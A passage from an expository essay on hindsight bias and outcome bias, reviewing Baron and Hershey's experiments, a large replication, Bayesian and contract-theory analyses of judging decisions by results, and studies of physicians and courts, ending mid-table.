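An outcome also looks more predictable when explanations for it come to mind easily. In experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and their colleagues, people who listed two reasons for what had happened showed more hindsight bias than people who listed ten, although ten reasons should have made the outcome look more predictable if only their content counted. Apparently, people found it easy to list two reasons and took the ease as a sign that the outcome had been obvious. The effect disappeared when the researchers led people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something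 irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

### Protecting oneself

People may also have reasons to want the past to look predictable. Roese and Vohs report that people with a stronger need for control or certainty show more hindsight bias. Protecting self-esteem can reduce the bias, since a manager whose project failed can avoid blame by insisting nobody could have seen it coming. If these motives matter, the bias should depend on whose decision it was, even when everyone has the same information.

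Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, but others found more. For example, when Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Roese and Vohs discuss the possibility that the effect depends on whether people had control over the outcome. People responsible for a failure may protect themselves by calling it unforeseeable, while bystanders can take credit for having known. Another possibility is that a bad outcome prompts people to search for causes, which makes it seem more inevitable, while the wish to avoid blame makes it seem less foreseeable.

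Both proposals are plausible, but together they let researchers explain almost any result after the fact. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* calls the evidence for motivational factors generally weak. The bias also occurs without motives, since Fischhoff's students had nothing at stake in the Gurkha war. Motives probably strengthen or weaken a bias that has other causes.

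### Can a judge undo the effect?

If hindsight bias came only from failed recall, people could correct it by looking up their original written estimates, but this would not help a reviewer who had never made one. If it came from anchoring, she could adjust further away from the outcome, although she would have to guess how far. If it came from a causal story, it might weaken when she saw how the same facts could have led to a different outcome. If it came from self-protection, a reviewer with no stake in the case would avoid it.

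Hindsight bias is harder to correct when it comes from assimilation and knowledge updating. A reviewer cannot simply unlearn what an outcome taught her, and when she tries to imagine the earlier situation, she judges it with what she knows now. Kreis and colleagues consider hindsight bias an inevitable by-product of learning to the extent that people reconstruct their estimates in this way. The reviewer would need outside evidence of how things had looked, such as estimates from people who do not know the result.

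Kreis and colleagues cite experiments in which hindsight bias persisted even after researchers had fully explained it to participants. Telling people that the "correct" answers were unreliable, or were only another person's guesses, reduced the bias but did not remove it. Learning does not easily explain this, because an unreliable number should teach people little. Nor does anchoring, because the experiments with false labels suggest that merely seeing a number has no effect. Kreis and colleagues reply that people take in any relevant number more or less automatically, which would also explain why instructions to ignore it have so little effect.

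However, Salmen and colleagues found that people can at least partly set aside a known result. They reversed the usual order of the memory design, so participants first estimated probabilities with hindsight and were then told to estimate them as if they didn't know the result. The second estimates were lower. Participants may have partly recovered the uninformed view, or they may only have understood that the researchers wanted a lower number and subtracted an amount that seemed fair.

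## How did Baron and Hershey separate outcome bias from hindsight?

To keep hindsight bias out of their experiments, Baron and Hershey presented every decision as a gamble and told participants the probability of each result, such as the 8% risk of death in the heart case. If participants still rated the decision higher when the patient lived, a changed estimate of the risk was unlikely to be the reason.

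In Experiment 1, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3, for a decision that was incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for one that was clearly correct and whose opposite would have been inexcusable. A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs that differed only in how things turned out. Every student rated both halves of each pair, with other cases in between. These are the average ratings:

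| Decision | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a worthless test | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Physician chooses between two tests, result shows disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Physician chooses between two tests, result shows disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

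On average, students rated the successes 0.70 points higher than the failures. They rated the success higher in 44.3% of pairs and the failure higher in 9.3%. In the other 46.4% they rated both the same, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. The effect would probably have been larger if each student had seen only one version.

The largest differences came from the choice between two tests, for which there is a correct rating. The patient was equally likely to have disease A, which surgery always cured, or disease B, which treatment cured a third of the time. The test the physician chose correctly identified 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, while the other test identified 86% and 98%. If patients recover only after the right treatment, the physician's test leads to a cure in 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × ⅓ = 59.3% of cases, and the other test in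 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.98 × ⅓ = 59.3%. The tests are equally good, so the correct rating is 0. Students rated the choice close to 0 when the patient recovered but at about −1.3 when the operation failed, so the bias here seems to have consisted of lowering the rating after a failure. For the other decisions, we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, because no group rated the decisions without knowing the result.

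### Did students mean a bad decision or a bad result?

The students might have thought they were supposed to rate the result, so Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in Experiment 1 whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they had not taken the outcome into account, yet all four had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

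Experiment 4 examined this more thoroughly. Students rated 12 decisions on a scale from −30 to 30 and predicted how competent the physician would be at making future decisions. They were told to imagine that patients would use these predictions to choose a physician. On the competence scale, 100 stood for the best physician in the United States and 50 for one in the middle. The instructions stated that hospital staff carried out the operations, so a death could not reflect the physician's skill as a surgeon, and that the physician had no relevant information beyond what the students read.

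Afterwards, Baron and Hershey asked the students whether the outcome should count, and analysed only the ratings of those who said no. That left 29 students for the decision ratings and 25 for the competence ratings. These students still rated decisions 2.90 points higher after good outcomes, and expected the physician to be 3.41 points more competent. The two effects had a correlation of 0.85 across students.

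The outcome changed students' ratings only slightly. They rated the decision higher after the better outcome in 31.0% of pairs and lower in 12.6%, which leaves 56.3% with equal ratings. (The paper prints 43.7% for equal ratings, but that is the sum of the other two figures, allowing for rounding.) More than half of the competence effect came from a single pair, in which a physician's expected competence was 77.8 after successful heart surgery and 66.2 after a death. The experiment is good evidence that people who reject using outcomes to judge decisions can still be influenced by them, but weaker evidence that the bias affects every prediction about a decision maker.

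### The loser who had decided better

In the first four experiments, students saw cases that differed only in the result, which might have suggested to them that the result mattered. In Experiment 5, each student therefore saw only one result. Baron and Hershey also asked about trust instead of asking students to rate the decision. They had 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making imagine that another student would choose gambles for both of them. Participants said whether they would let the other student choose if they received or paid various amounts, up to $5 either way. They answered once knowing nothing about the other student, and again after reading about two of that student's choices.

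Each choice was between two decks of cards, and a red card won $20 for both players. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown proportion of red. The imaginary student always drew first from one deck and then from the other, and either won both times or lost both times.

A draw from the mystery deck gives some information about its contents. If every proportion of red cards is equally likely at the start, drawing one red card raises the chance that the next card is red to two-thirds, and drawing a black card lowers it to one-third. With the ordinary deck, the chance is always one-half. So someone who wins with the mystery deck should use it again, and someone who loses with it should switch. Since the imaginary student switched in either case, the student who lost made the better second choice. The table shows how many participants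 changed their willingness to let the other student choose.

| First deck and results | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, two wins | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, two losses | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Participants trusted the winner more in both conditions, even when the loser had decided better. Few noticed that a player could learn from the mystery deck, so most probably did not realise that the loser had made the better choice. But missing this cannot explain why they preferred the winner. It is also irrelevant when the player started with the ordinary deck, because then winners and losers had decided equally well. About 60% of participants did not change their answers. Only one of the participants who showed the bias mentioned the outcome when justifying their view of the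 other student.

### Did students believe the probabilities?

Baron and Hershey used monetary gambles in Experiment 3 to make it harder for students to doubt what they read, since there was no further relevant information to find. Forty students rated 16 choices on a scale from −30 to 30. Baron and Hershey told them to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each gamble and that the decision maker knew nothing relevant that the students didn't know.

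In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. Students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four pairs of gambles, the average difference was 9.9 points. In Experiment 2, which used the same scale, the difference for operations was 4 to 5 points. If disbelief in the stated odds were the main cause of the bias, the bias should have been smaller for the gambles. The comparison is rough, however, because different students took part and a simple gamble gives people little to judge apart from the result.

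Experiment 4 provides another check because the risk was uncertain in half of its surgical cases. For heart surgery, for example, one hospital study put the risk of death at 4% and another at 12%, with no reason to prefer either. After a death, students could have persuaded themselves that the higher figure was right. If outcomes affected ratings mainly by changing students' estimates of the risk, the bias should have been larger in these cases. It was not significantly larger, although a study of 29 students could easily miss a difference.

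Experiments in economics have also found the bias when people know exactly what the decision maker did. In *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), participants judged the effort of agents acting for them. Luck influenced the participants' judgments even though they could observe the effort perfectly. In *Good decision vs. good results* (2021), participants told agents how much to invest. They were more satisfied with agents who ignored the request and happened to succeed than with agents who followed it and failed. Satisfaction is weaker evidence than a rating of the decision, since people can be pleased about making money without thinking the agent chose well.

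Together, these results suggest that disbelief in the stated probabilities is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But Baron and Hershey did not ask students to repeat the probabilities after learning the outcome, so some may still have thought the stated risk was too low.

### The effect of the option not taken

In Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey also told students what the rejected option would have paid. When the man took the certain $200, students rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across four such pairs, the average difference was 5.0 points, about half the effect of winning or losing a gamble he had actually taken. The man received the same amount of money either way, so students who confused his decision with what he got would have had no reason to rate it differently.

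Baron and Hershey based this test on regret theory, which holds that people choose partly by comparing what they expect to receive with what they would miss. For example, an investor who did not buy a share may feel pleased when its price falls.

Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, studied the same effect with payments. An agent chose between a lottery and a safe asset on behalf of another participant, who received the proceeds and then divided money between the agent and a third person. Recipients blamed agents for the lottery's outcome whichever option the agents had chosen, so an agent who chose the safe asset could be blamed when the lottery would have paid well.

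Comparison with the rejected option can even reverse outcome bias. In two gambling experiments reported in *A reverse outcome bias*, Boles and Messick (1995) found that, under some conditions, people thought winners had made worse decisions than losers who had made the same choice. A player who wins $10 may look foolish if another option would certainly have paid $50, while a player who loses $10 may look sensible if the other option would have cost $50. People were more likely to make such comparisons when they knew what the alternative would have produced or when another person received that outcome. They were still judging the decision by its result, but they compared the result with the alternative instead of with what the player had at the start.

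### A replication with 692 people

Baron and Hershey's 1988 samples were small, especially in Experiment 1. Aiyer and colleagues repeated that experiment's four heart surgery cases with 692 people recruited online, after registering their plan in advance. Each person read only one case, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions correctly, including what the risk of death was and whether the operation had succeeded.

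On the original scale from −3 to 3, decisions received an average rating of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect was d = 1.10 when the physician decided and d = 0.77 when the patient did. The corresponding values in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, but they are not directly comparable because they come from pairs of ratings by the same people. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that their comprehension questions may have enlarged the effect by drawing attention to the outcome. Their result still makes it very unlikely that the original finding was a chance result from a small sample, but it supports the finding only for this one medical story, since they did not repeat the other cases.

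Participants rated physicians and patients almost equally after success, but rated physicians lower after failure, averaging 0.45 compared with 0.90 for patients. Both averages were above zero, so participants on the whole still thought the operation had been the right choice.

Unlike the original students, most participants in the online replication thought the outcome should count when rating a decision. In Experiment 4, 29 of the 33 students said it should not. In the replication, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 44 people, or about 6%, answered below the midpoint. (The replication's discussion reverses this and describes the 44 as the people who thought outcomes important.) Most participants in the replication may therefore have counted the outcome deliberately. If so, they were still wrong by Baron and Hershey's standard, but they weren't breaking a rule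 they accepted.

The two groups may have answered differently because the students saw the same decisions end both well and badly, which makes it easier to notice that the outcome is irrelevant, while the online participants saw only one ending. The online sample was also more varied, which could also have contributed. Neither study can separate these explanations.

The 44 people who thought that the outcome should not count also showed the bias. They rated decisions 1.71 on average after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64, p = 0.03). A result with that p-value should have a 95% confidence interval that almost reaches zero, so the printed interval of 0.21 to 1.08 is probably too narrow. The result agrees with the original experiments, but the group is too small to give a precise estimate.

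### Why do outcomes affect the rating?

Baron and Hershey suggest that an outcome draws attention to some arguments more than others. After a patient dies, the risk of death stands out as a reason against operating, although it was just as good a reason beforehand. In Experiment 2, they asked 41 students to rate both the decisions and the importance of arguments such as the possibility that the operation would cause death. If this explanation is right, students should give more weight to the arguments for a decision when it turns out well.

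Knowing the outcome changed how much weight subjects gave the arguments when a physician chose surgery, but not when a patient chose it or in cases about a cancer test. Outcome bias appeared in all three sets of cases, so attention to different arguments can explain only part of it. Similarly, in Experiment 3, winning or losing a gamble changed which arguments students thought important, but learning what a rejected gamble would have paid did not, even though it changed their ratings.

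The cancer cases also show that an outcome can matter less than a mistake about the decision itself. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to start treatment at once only if the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would have raised the chance of cancer to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, so it could not have justified treatment. The physician was therefore right to skip the X-ray. Students rated skipping it at −9.3 if the woman had cancer and −1.0 if she did not. They rated the pointless X-ray at 11.2 and 16.8 respectively. The outcome changed the ratings by 5.6 to 8.3 points, but students preferred the X-ray by about 18 to 20 points. (The paper gives the average effect of the outcome in these cases as 3.50, about half of what its own table implies.)

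In the replication, 29 of 175 people raised ethical concerns about the physician's decision after the operation failed, compared with 16 of 177 after it succeeded. They objected mostly because they thought the patient should have made the decision, an objection that is equally strong whatever the outcome. The difference between the two groups fits the attention explanation.

Baron and Hershey also propose that people overgeneralise the useful rule that a bad result is a sign of a bad decision. People may learn this rule from seeing others punished for bad results, then apply it even when they already have all the relevant information. Some students in Experiment 4 defended the use of outcomes in this way, and the rule could explain why so many online participants thought that outcomes should count. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly. It also can't be the whole explanation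 if people only apply the rule deliberately, because those who rejected the use of outcomes were biased too.

A third possible cause is a belief that some people are consistently lucky. One student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Anyone who believes this has a reason to let the winner in Experiment 5 choose again. The only evidence is a few such comments, and Baron and Hershey did not test the idea.

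Aiyer and colleagues looked for causes by asking participants how responsible the decision maker was and whether most people would have made the same choice. Participants assigned more responsibility after success (an average of 6.01 out of 7) than after failure (5.51). Walster had found the opposite for drivers in accidents. Participants were also more likely to think that others would have chosen the operation if it succeeded (4.04 out of 5) than if it failed (3.78).

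In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about what others would do accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. Responsibility and the stated importance of outcomes did not help explain it. Participants answered questions about these factors after rating the decision, so rating it highly may have led them to think others would choose the operation.

### Outcome bias before the outcome

Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, argue that outcome bias also affects decisions as people make them. People expect to feel better about spending money or effort if they end up succeeding, so they spend more when success is already likely. Lewis and Simmons describe this with a weighted average:

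willingness to invest = (1 − w) × improvement in expected value + w × final expected value

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about the likely result relative to what their investment adds. Suppose w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points adds $1 in expected value, whatever the starting chance. But the formula predicts that people will pay 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60 to go from 80% to 90%, and 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20 to go from 10% to 20%.

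In a laboratory study with real prizes, 158 participants decided whether to improve their chances of winning by repeatedly typing "ab". Typing it 110 times, for example, could raise the chance of winning a $5 gift card from 3% to 15%, or from 85% to 97%. The odds that participants agreed to type were about 3.5 times as high when they were already likely to win.

Lewis and Simmons also tested whether people judge a purchase by a result that it did not affect. They asked 403 people to imagine a raffle with 100 tickets and a $200 prize. Some started with tickets 1 to 60 and others with tickets 1 to 30, and all bought the next ten for $10. The winning number was 50, so the extra tickets did not change who won. People who won rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7, and those who lost rated it 3.18. The ten tickets had an expected value of $20 in both groups, so the purchase was equally good. But the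 winners had started with better odds, and people are more eager to improve their chances when they are already likely to win. Some of the difference may therefore come from the starting odds instead of the result.

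## When is it reasonable to judge a decision by its result?

A result is evidence about a decision when bad decisions lead to it more often than good ones do. Suppose that 20% of physicians' decisions are careless, and that 24% of careless decisions fail, compared with 8% of careful ones. In 1,000 decisions, the expected numbers are:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 48 | 152 | 200 |
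| Careful | 64 | 736 | 800 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

Careless decisions make up 48 of the 112 failures, or about 43%. A reviewer who knows only that a decision failed should therefore raise the probability that it was careless from 20% to 43%. After a success, she should lower it to 152 out of 888, or about 17%. The failure is evidence of carelessness, but the decision was still more likely to have been careful than careless.

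The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result after a bad decision divided by its probability after a good one. Here it is 24 ÷ 8 = 3. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds of a bad decision by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) applies the rule to court cases. In its example, half of all decisions are bad, and bad outcomes follow 75% of bad decisions and 25% of good ones. The ratio is again 3, but a bad outcome raises the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%, because bad decisions were more common than in the earlier example.

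Now suppose the reviewer knows that the operation carried an 8% risk of death whether or not the physician chose it carefully. She still puts the chance of carelessness at 20%. In 1,000 such decisions, there would be 16 deaths after careless decisions and 64 after careful ones. Careless decisions would account for 16 of the 80 deaths, which is still 20%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the death gives her no reason to change her estimate. Baron and Hershey created this situation in their experiments by stating the risk.

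Outcomes are also a poor way to choose which decisions to review. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. In the table, reviewing only failures would miss 152 of the 200 careless decisions.

### What can a result reveal?

Wittlin separates establishing the facts around a decision from judging whether the decision was acceptable given those facts. An outcome can help only with establishing the facts. A patient's death, for example, may be evidence that the risk was high or that the physician skipped an examination. Once a reviewer knows how high the risk was and whether the physician did the examination, she learns nothing more from the death about whether the risk was worth taking.

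*Sherrod v. Berry*, an American case from 1988 that Wittlin discusses, shows how hard it can be to apply this distinction. A police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and said the driver had seemed to be reaching for a weapon. The driver turned out to be unarmed. A majority of the appeal court held that this was irrelevant, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Their argument is sound while those facts are in dispute, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as if drawing a gun. If a clear video had shown the movement, the jury would have learned little more from the fact that he was unarmed.

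Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are most useful for judging a decision when the decision maker knew much more than the judge does, especially if the decision maker has a reason to mislead the judge about that knowledge.

According to Wittlin, an outcome counts against someone who estimated a risk only if it suggests that the estimate was wrong and the error suggests that the estimate was unreasonable. Kelman, Fallas and Folger had argued that a dry day should not count against a forecaster who gave an 80% chance of rain. Wittlin agrees if we know that the weather behaved in a way no meteorologist could have predicted, because a good forecaster would then have been no more likely to get it right. If we don't know why it stayed dry, the dry day is evidence against him, but only weak evidence, because even a perfect forecaster should see a dry day after one in five forecasts of an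 80% chance of rain.

### How little one result shows

Suppose one hospital's policy leads to an 8% death rate and another's to 12%. A patient's death is then 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times as likely under the second policy. If a reviewer initially thinks the patient was equally likely to have been treated under either policy, the death should raise the probability of the second policy only from 50% to 60%.

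To tell the policies apart reliably, she would need many more patients. A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The number of cases required for each policy is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With only 50 patients under each policy, the riskier one would produce fewer deaths about one time in five. Larger differences are much easier to detect. About 80 cases per group would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 8% from one of 24%.

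These calculations help with a dispute about whether judging by outcomes is a bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised earlier research for failing to establish that it is. A reply with the same main title, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), objects that their criticism relies on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that if A leads to B, and B has happened, A must have happened too. The probabilistic version is partly valid, because if bad decisions fail more often than good ones, a failure makes it more probable that the decision was bad. But it does not follow that the decision was probably bad, as the 43% in the table shows. The reply also argues that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

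### Paying for results

An employer who ties a worker's pay to results has a different aim from a reviewer. She wants to influence choices that the worker has not made yet. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyses the case in which she cannot see how much effort the worker makes, and the result depends on both effort and luck. A fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on results does, but it also exposes him to luck, which a risk-averse worker dislikes. The best contract balances the two. If the employer herself doesn't mind risk, it satisfies this condition:

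1 ÷ U′(s) = λ + μ × (fₐ ÷ f)

Here s is the pay for a given result, and U′(s) is how much the worker values a little more money at that level of pay. The term f is the probability of the result (strictly, its probability density), and fₐ is how fast f rises as effort increases. The number λ sets the general level of pay, and μ, which is positive, sets how strongly pay depends on results. The worker therefore earns more for results that greater effort makes more likely.

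Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines a machine's expected running time. In his numerical version, the best contract pays (¼ + x/2)² if the machine runs for time x, and the repairman responds with enough effort to make the expected running time ½. He earns 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it lasts the expected time and 9/16 if it lasts twice as long. If the employer could see his effort, she would pay a fixed 1/4 and ask for twice as much effort.

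Holmstrom also proved what economists call the informativeness principle. Adding further information to a contract can make both sides better off only if it shows something about effort that the result does not. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman does not control. Finding out which part failed is useful, and for the same running time he should earn more if it was the part outside his control. Similarly, when a natural disaster destroys a crop, farm workers should bear no more than their normal share of the risk. Holmstrom's proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends his analysis to cases where this shortcut may fail.

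The principle also limits how much the size of a loss should matter. If a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the damage, and the insurer doesn't mind risk, the best policy charges the driver the same amount for every accident, because once an accident has happened, the amount of damage is no further evidence of how careful the driver was.

Holmstrom notes that in his model the employer can work out from the contract how much effort a rational repairman will make. She pays him less after an early breakdown because he would have less reason to make an effort if his pay did not depend on the result. A person can therefore lose money under a reasonable contract without having been lazy or decided badly. Similarly, when developers use outcomes as a reward in training an AI system, a low reward does not necessarily mean that the system decided badly.

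If the employer can see exactly what the worker chose, she can reward the choice itself, and rewarding the result may encourage bad choices. For example, a worker might choose between two lotteries settled by the same draw from three numbered balls. Lottery A pays $10, $20 and $33 for balls 1, 2 and 3, and lottery B pays $19, $32 and $9. Each prize in B is a dollar less than one in A, so A is the better choice for anyone who wants more money. But B pays more on two of the three draws, so an employer who gives a bonus whenever the chosen lottery beats the other would reward B twice as often as A. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a planned experiment on whether outcome-based bonuses create incentives to choose the worse lottery.

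### Is hindsight bias a bias?

Someone judging a decision without knowing how risky it was has to estimate the risk, and the result may help. Hedden's 2019 philosophy paper, *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that hindsight bias is therefore often rational. He defines the bias roughly as learning that an event happened and then becoming more confident that the earlier evidence supported it.

One concerns what the evidence was. Its premises are:

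1. An outsider rarely has all the evidence that the decision maker had. A therapist, for example, has observed things about a patient that a short case description leaves out.
2. Evidence supports true claims more often than false ones.

Learning that an event happened therefore makes it more likely that the decision maker's evidence pointed towards it. Baron and Hershey accept much the same reasoning about actor information, which the decision maker has but the judge lacks.

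Hedden's other argument applies even if the judge has all the decision maker's evidence. It has three premises:

1. The judge may be unsure how strongly the evidence supports the event.
2. The event is more probable if the evidence supports it strongly.
3. If one fact makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable.

If someone is unsure how strongly her evidence supported an event, learning that it happened should raise her estimate of that support. In Hedden's example, someone analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives a 0.1% chance. She thinks the two versions are equally likely to be right until she learns that an exposed person developed the cancer. She should then be almost certain that 99.9% was the correct figure, even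 though the data she analysed haven't changed.

A critic could reply that a perfectly rational person would already know what the evidence supports. Hedden doubts this, because even someone who reasons perfectly may have grounds to suspect a mistake, for instance after hearing that her coffee contained a drug that usually disrupts reasoning. He adds that even if the critic is right, people who reason imperfectly are still sensible to adjust to the outcome.

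The argument justifies a shift of a particular size. Suppose events happen as often as the evidence suggests they should, and a judge is unsure which probability the evidence supports. If the probabilities she considers, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be right, have a mean of m and a variance of v, learning that the event happened should raise her estimate by v ÷ m. For example, a reviewer might be 90% sure that a patient's file supports an 8% risk of death and 10% sure that it supports 25%. Her average estimate is 9.7%, and a death should raise it to 12.4%. The death doesn't justify saying that the file clearly showed a 25% risk.

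By this measure, the shift in Fischhoff's first experiment was not obviously too large, so its size alone doesn't refute Hedden. Students who were told an ending gave it a probability of about 36% instead of 25%. That increase would be reasonable if their uncertainty about the right figure had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which is plausible for a short passage about an unfamiliar war.

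### False outcomes and published replies

Fischhoff's false endings are a better test of Hedden's claim that hindsight probably makes people more accurate about the earlier evidence. Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, so they were unrelated to what the passage supported, and shifting towards them could not, on average, have improved students' view of the evidence. But a student who believed a false ending had the same reason to change her mind as one who read a true ending. The experiment therefore shows that hindsight can mislead people, but not that they reasoned badly.

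To show that people reason badly, a study would have to use cases where they know the reported answer gives them little information. As described earlier, telling participants that the answers were unreliable, or were only another person's guesses, reduced hindsight bias but didn't remove it. Hedden would expect this reduction. The remaining bias may be an error, although another person's guess can still be weak evidence.

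An essay on the forum LessWrong, *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, extends Hedden's argument to people's memories of their own opinions. If someone is unsure how confident she was, and trusts her own judgment, learning that an event happened should raise her estimate of her earlier confidence. In symbols, P(e) is her earlier probability for the event e, and E is her best estimate of it:

E(P(e) | e) > E(P(e)) whenever P(e) is positively correlated with the truth of e

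Readers objected that someone who gave a probability of 60% knows what she said and should repeat it. The essay replied that the number may have misstated her real opinion. That is a reasonable defence if the question is how confident she really felt, but memory experiments test whether people recall the number they gave.

Someone who has forgotten how likely she thought an event was could still use the outcome as a clue. If her past estimates were higher for events that happened, it makes sense to guess a higher number for such events. But if she gave the clue the right weight, her guesses for those events would match her original estimates on average. A consistent shift towards the outcome, such as Fischhoff and Beyth found for Nixon's visits, suggests that people give it too much weight. One exception is when the events were unusually surprising, because even sensible guesses would then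 be too high.

In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) replies that psychologists often already recognise Hedden's principles and design their studies around them, and concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey (1988) support his point about design, noting that Fischhoff had asked what people with exactly the same information would say, so the outcome could not reveal anything more about what those people knew. That design answers Hedden's argument about what the evidence was, but not his argument about what it supported, because two people can read the same passage and still be unsure how probable it makes a British victory.

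Neither argument applies when participants are told the probability. A participant who accepts that an operation carried an 8% risk has no reason to revise that figure after one death. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that changing an estimate in hindsight is not rational when people have clear evidence of the objective probabilities. Hedden's argument therefore makes many demonstrations of hindsight bias harder to interpret, but it does not justify the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

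### When is the effect an error?

An outcome effect is clearly an error if the judge already knows everything relevant that the result could reveal about the decision. If she doesn't, she can still give the result too much weight. In the example with the table, she would be wrong to treat a 43% chance of carelessness as proof. Hedden accepts that people may change their estimates too much, or change them to protect their self-esteem.

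She can also penalise the physician twice for the same death. For example, she might raise her estimate of the risk supported by the file from 9.7% to 12.4% because the patient died, mark the physician down for accepting the higher risk, and then take off another point for the death itself.

Finally, like the physician who judged a colleague by a later X-ray, she may confuse what she has since learned with what the decision maker could have known.

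## Do these biases change verdicts in courts, hospitals and sport?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers who judged invented cases and lost nothing by getting them wrong. Professionals' training and experience, and sometimes the risk to their own jobs, might protect them from these biases. They also judge real cases, where it is harder to tell whether knowing the result biased their judgment or gave them useful information. To study professionals' judgments, researchers have given them case files with altered endings and looked for real situations in which luck decided between success and failure.

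### Physicians reviewing other physicians

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and didn't tell the reviewers what the study was about.

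The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the case description changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when it changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of descriptions. All the reviewers knew that something had gone wrong, so these figures measure only the effect of the injury's severity.

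The cases came from an American Society of Anesthesiologists project that had studied closed malpractice claims since 1985. The project relied on independent reviewers to assess how far substandard care had contributed to injuries, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a meeting report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. If reviewers rate care lower because an injury is severe, such a project will overestimate how often poor care contributes to severe injuries.

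Some of the shift could be reasonable, since permanent brain damage might suggest that a patient went without oxygen for longer than the file states. But a change of about 30 points would be justified only if the injury were strong evidence about care that the file doesn't record.

Another survey of physicians found almost no outcome bias. It used malpractice cases about whether a primary care physician should have referred a patient to a specialist, with quotations from medical experts on both sides. About 63% of 350 primary care physicians and 51% of 216 specialists replied. Changing the patient's outcome hardly altered the share who would have made a referral, while changing how the patient had first presented altered it substantially. The expert quotations may have reduced the bias by giving physicians arguments to weigh besides the outcome. But the survey included only three modified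 cases, so it is a narrower test than the one by Caplan and colleagues.

### The same flood before and after

American courts often define negligence with a formula by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The court has to use the probability as it stood before the accident.

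In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can ignore a known outcome when judging a decision. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge when necessary. A flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth the cost only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

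One group heard the evidence in a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence in a trial, set after the city had decided not to hire one and a barge had lodged under the bridge and flooded a bakery. The judge also warned some of the trial participants about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone.

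| Group | Supported the precaution or found the city liable |
|---|---|
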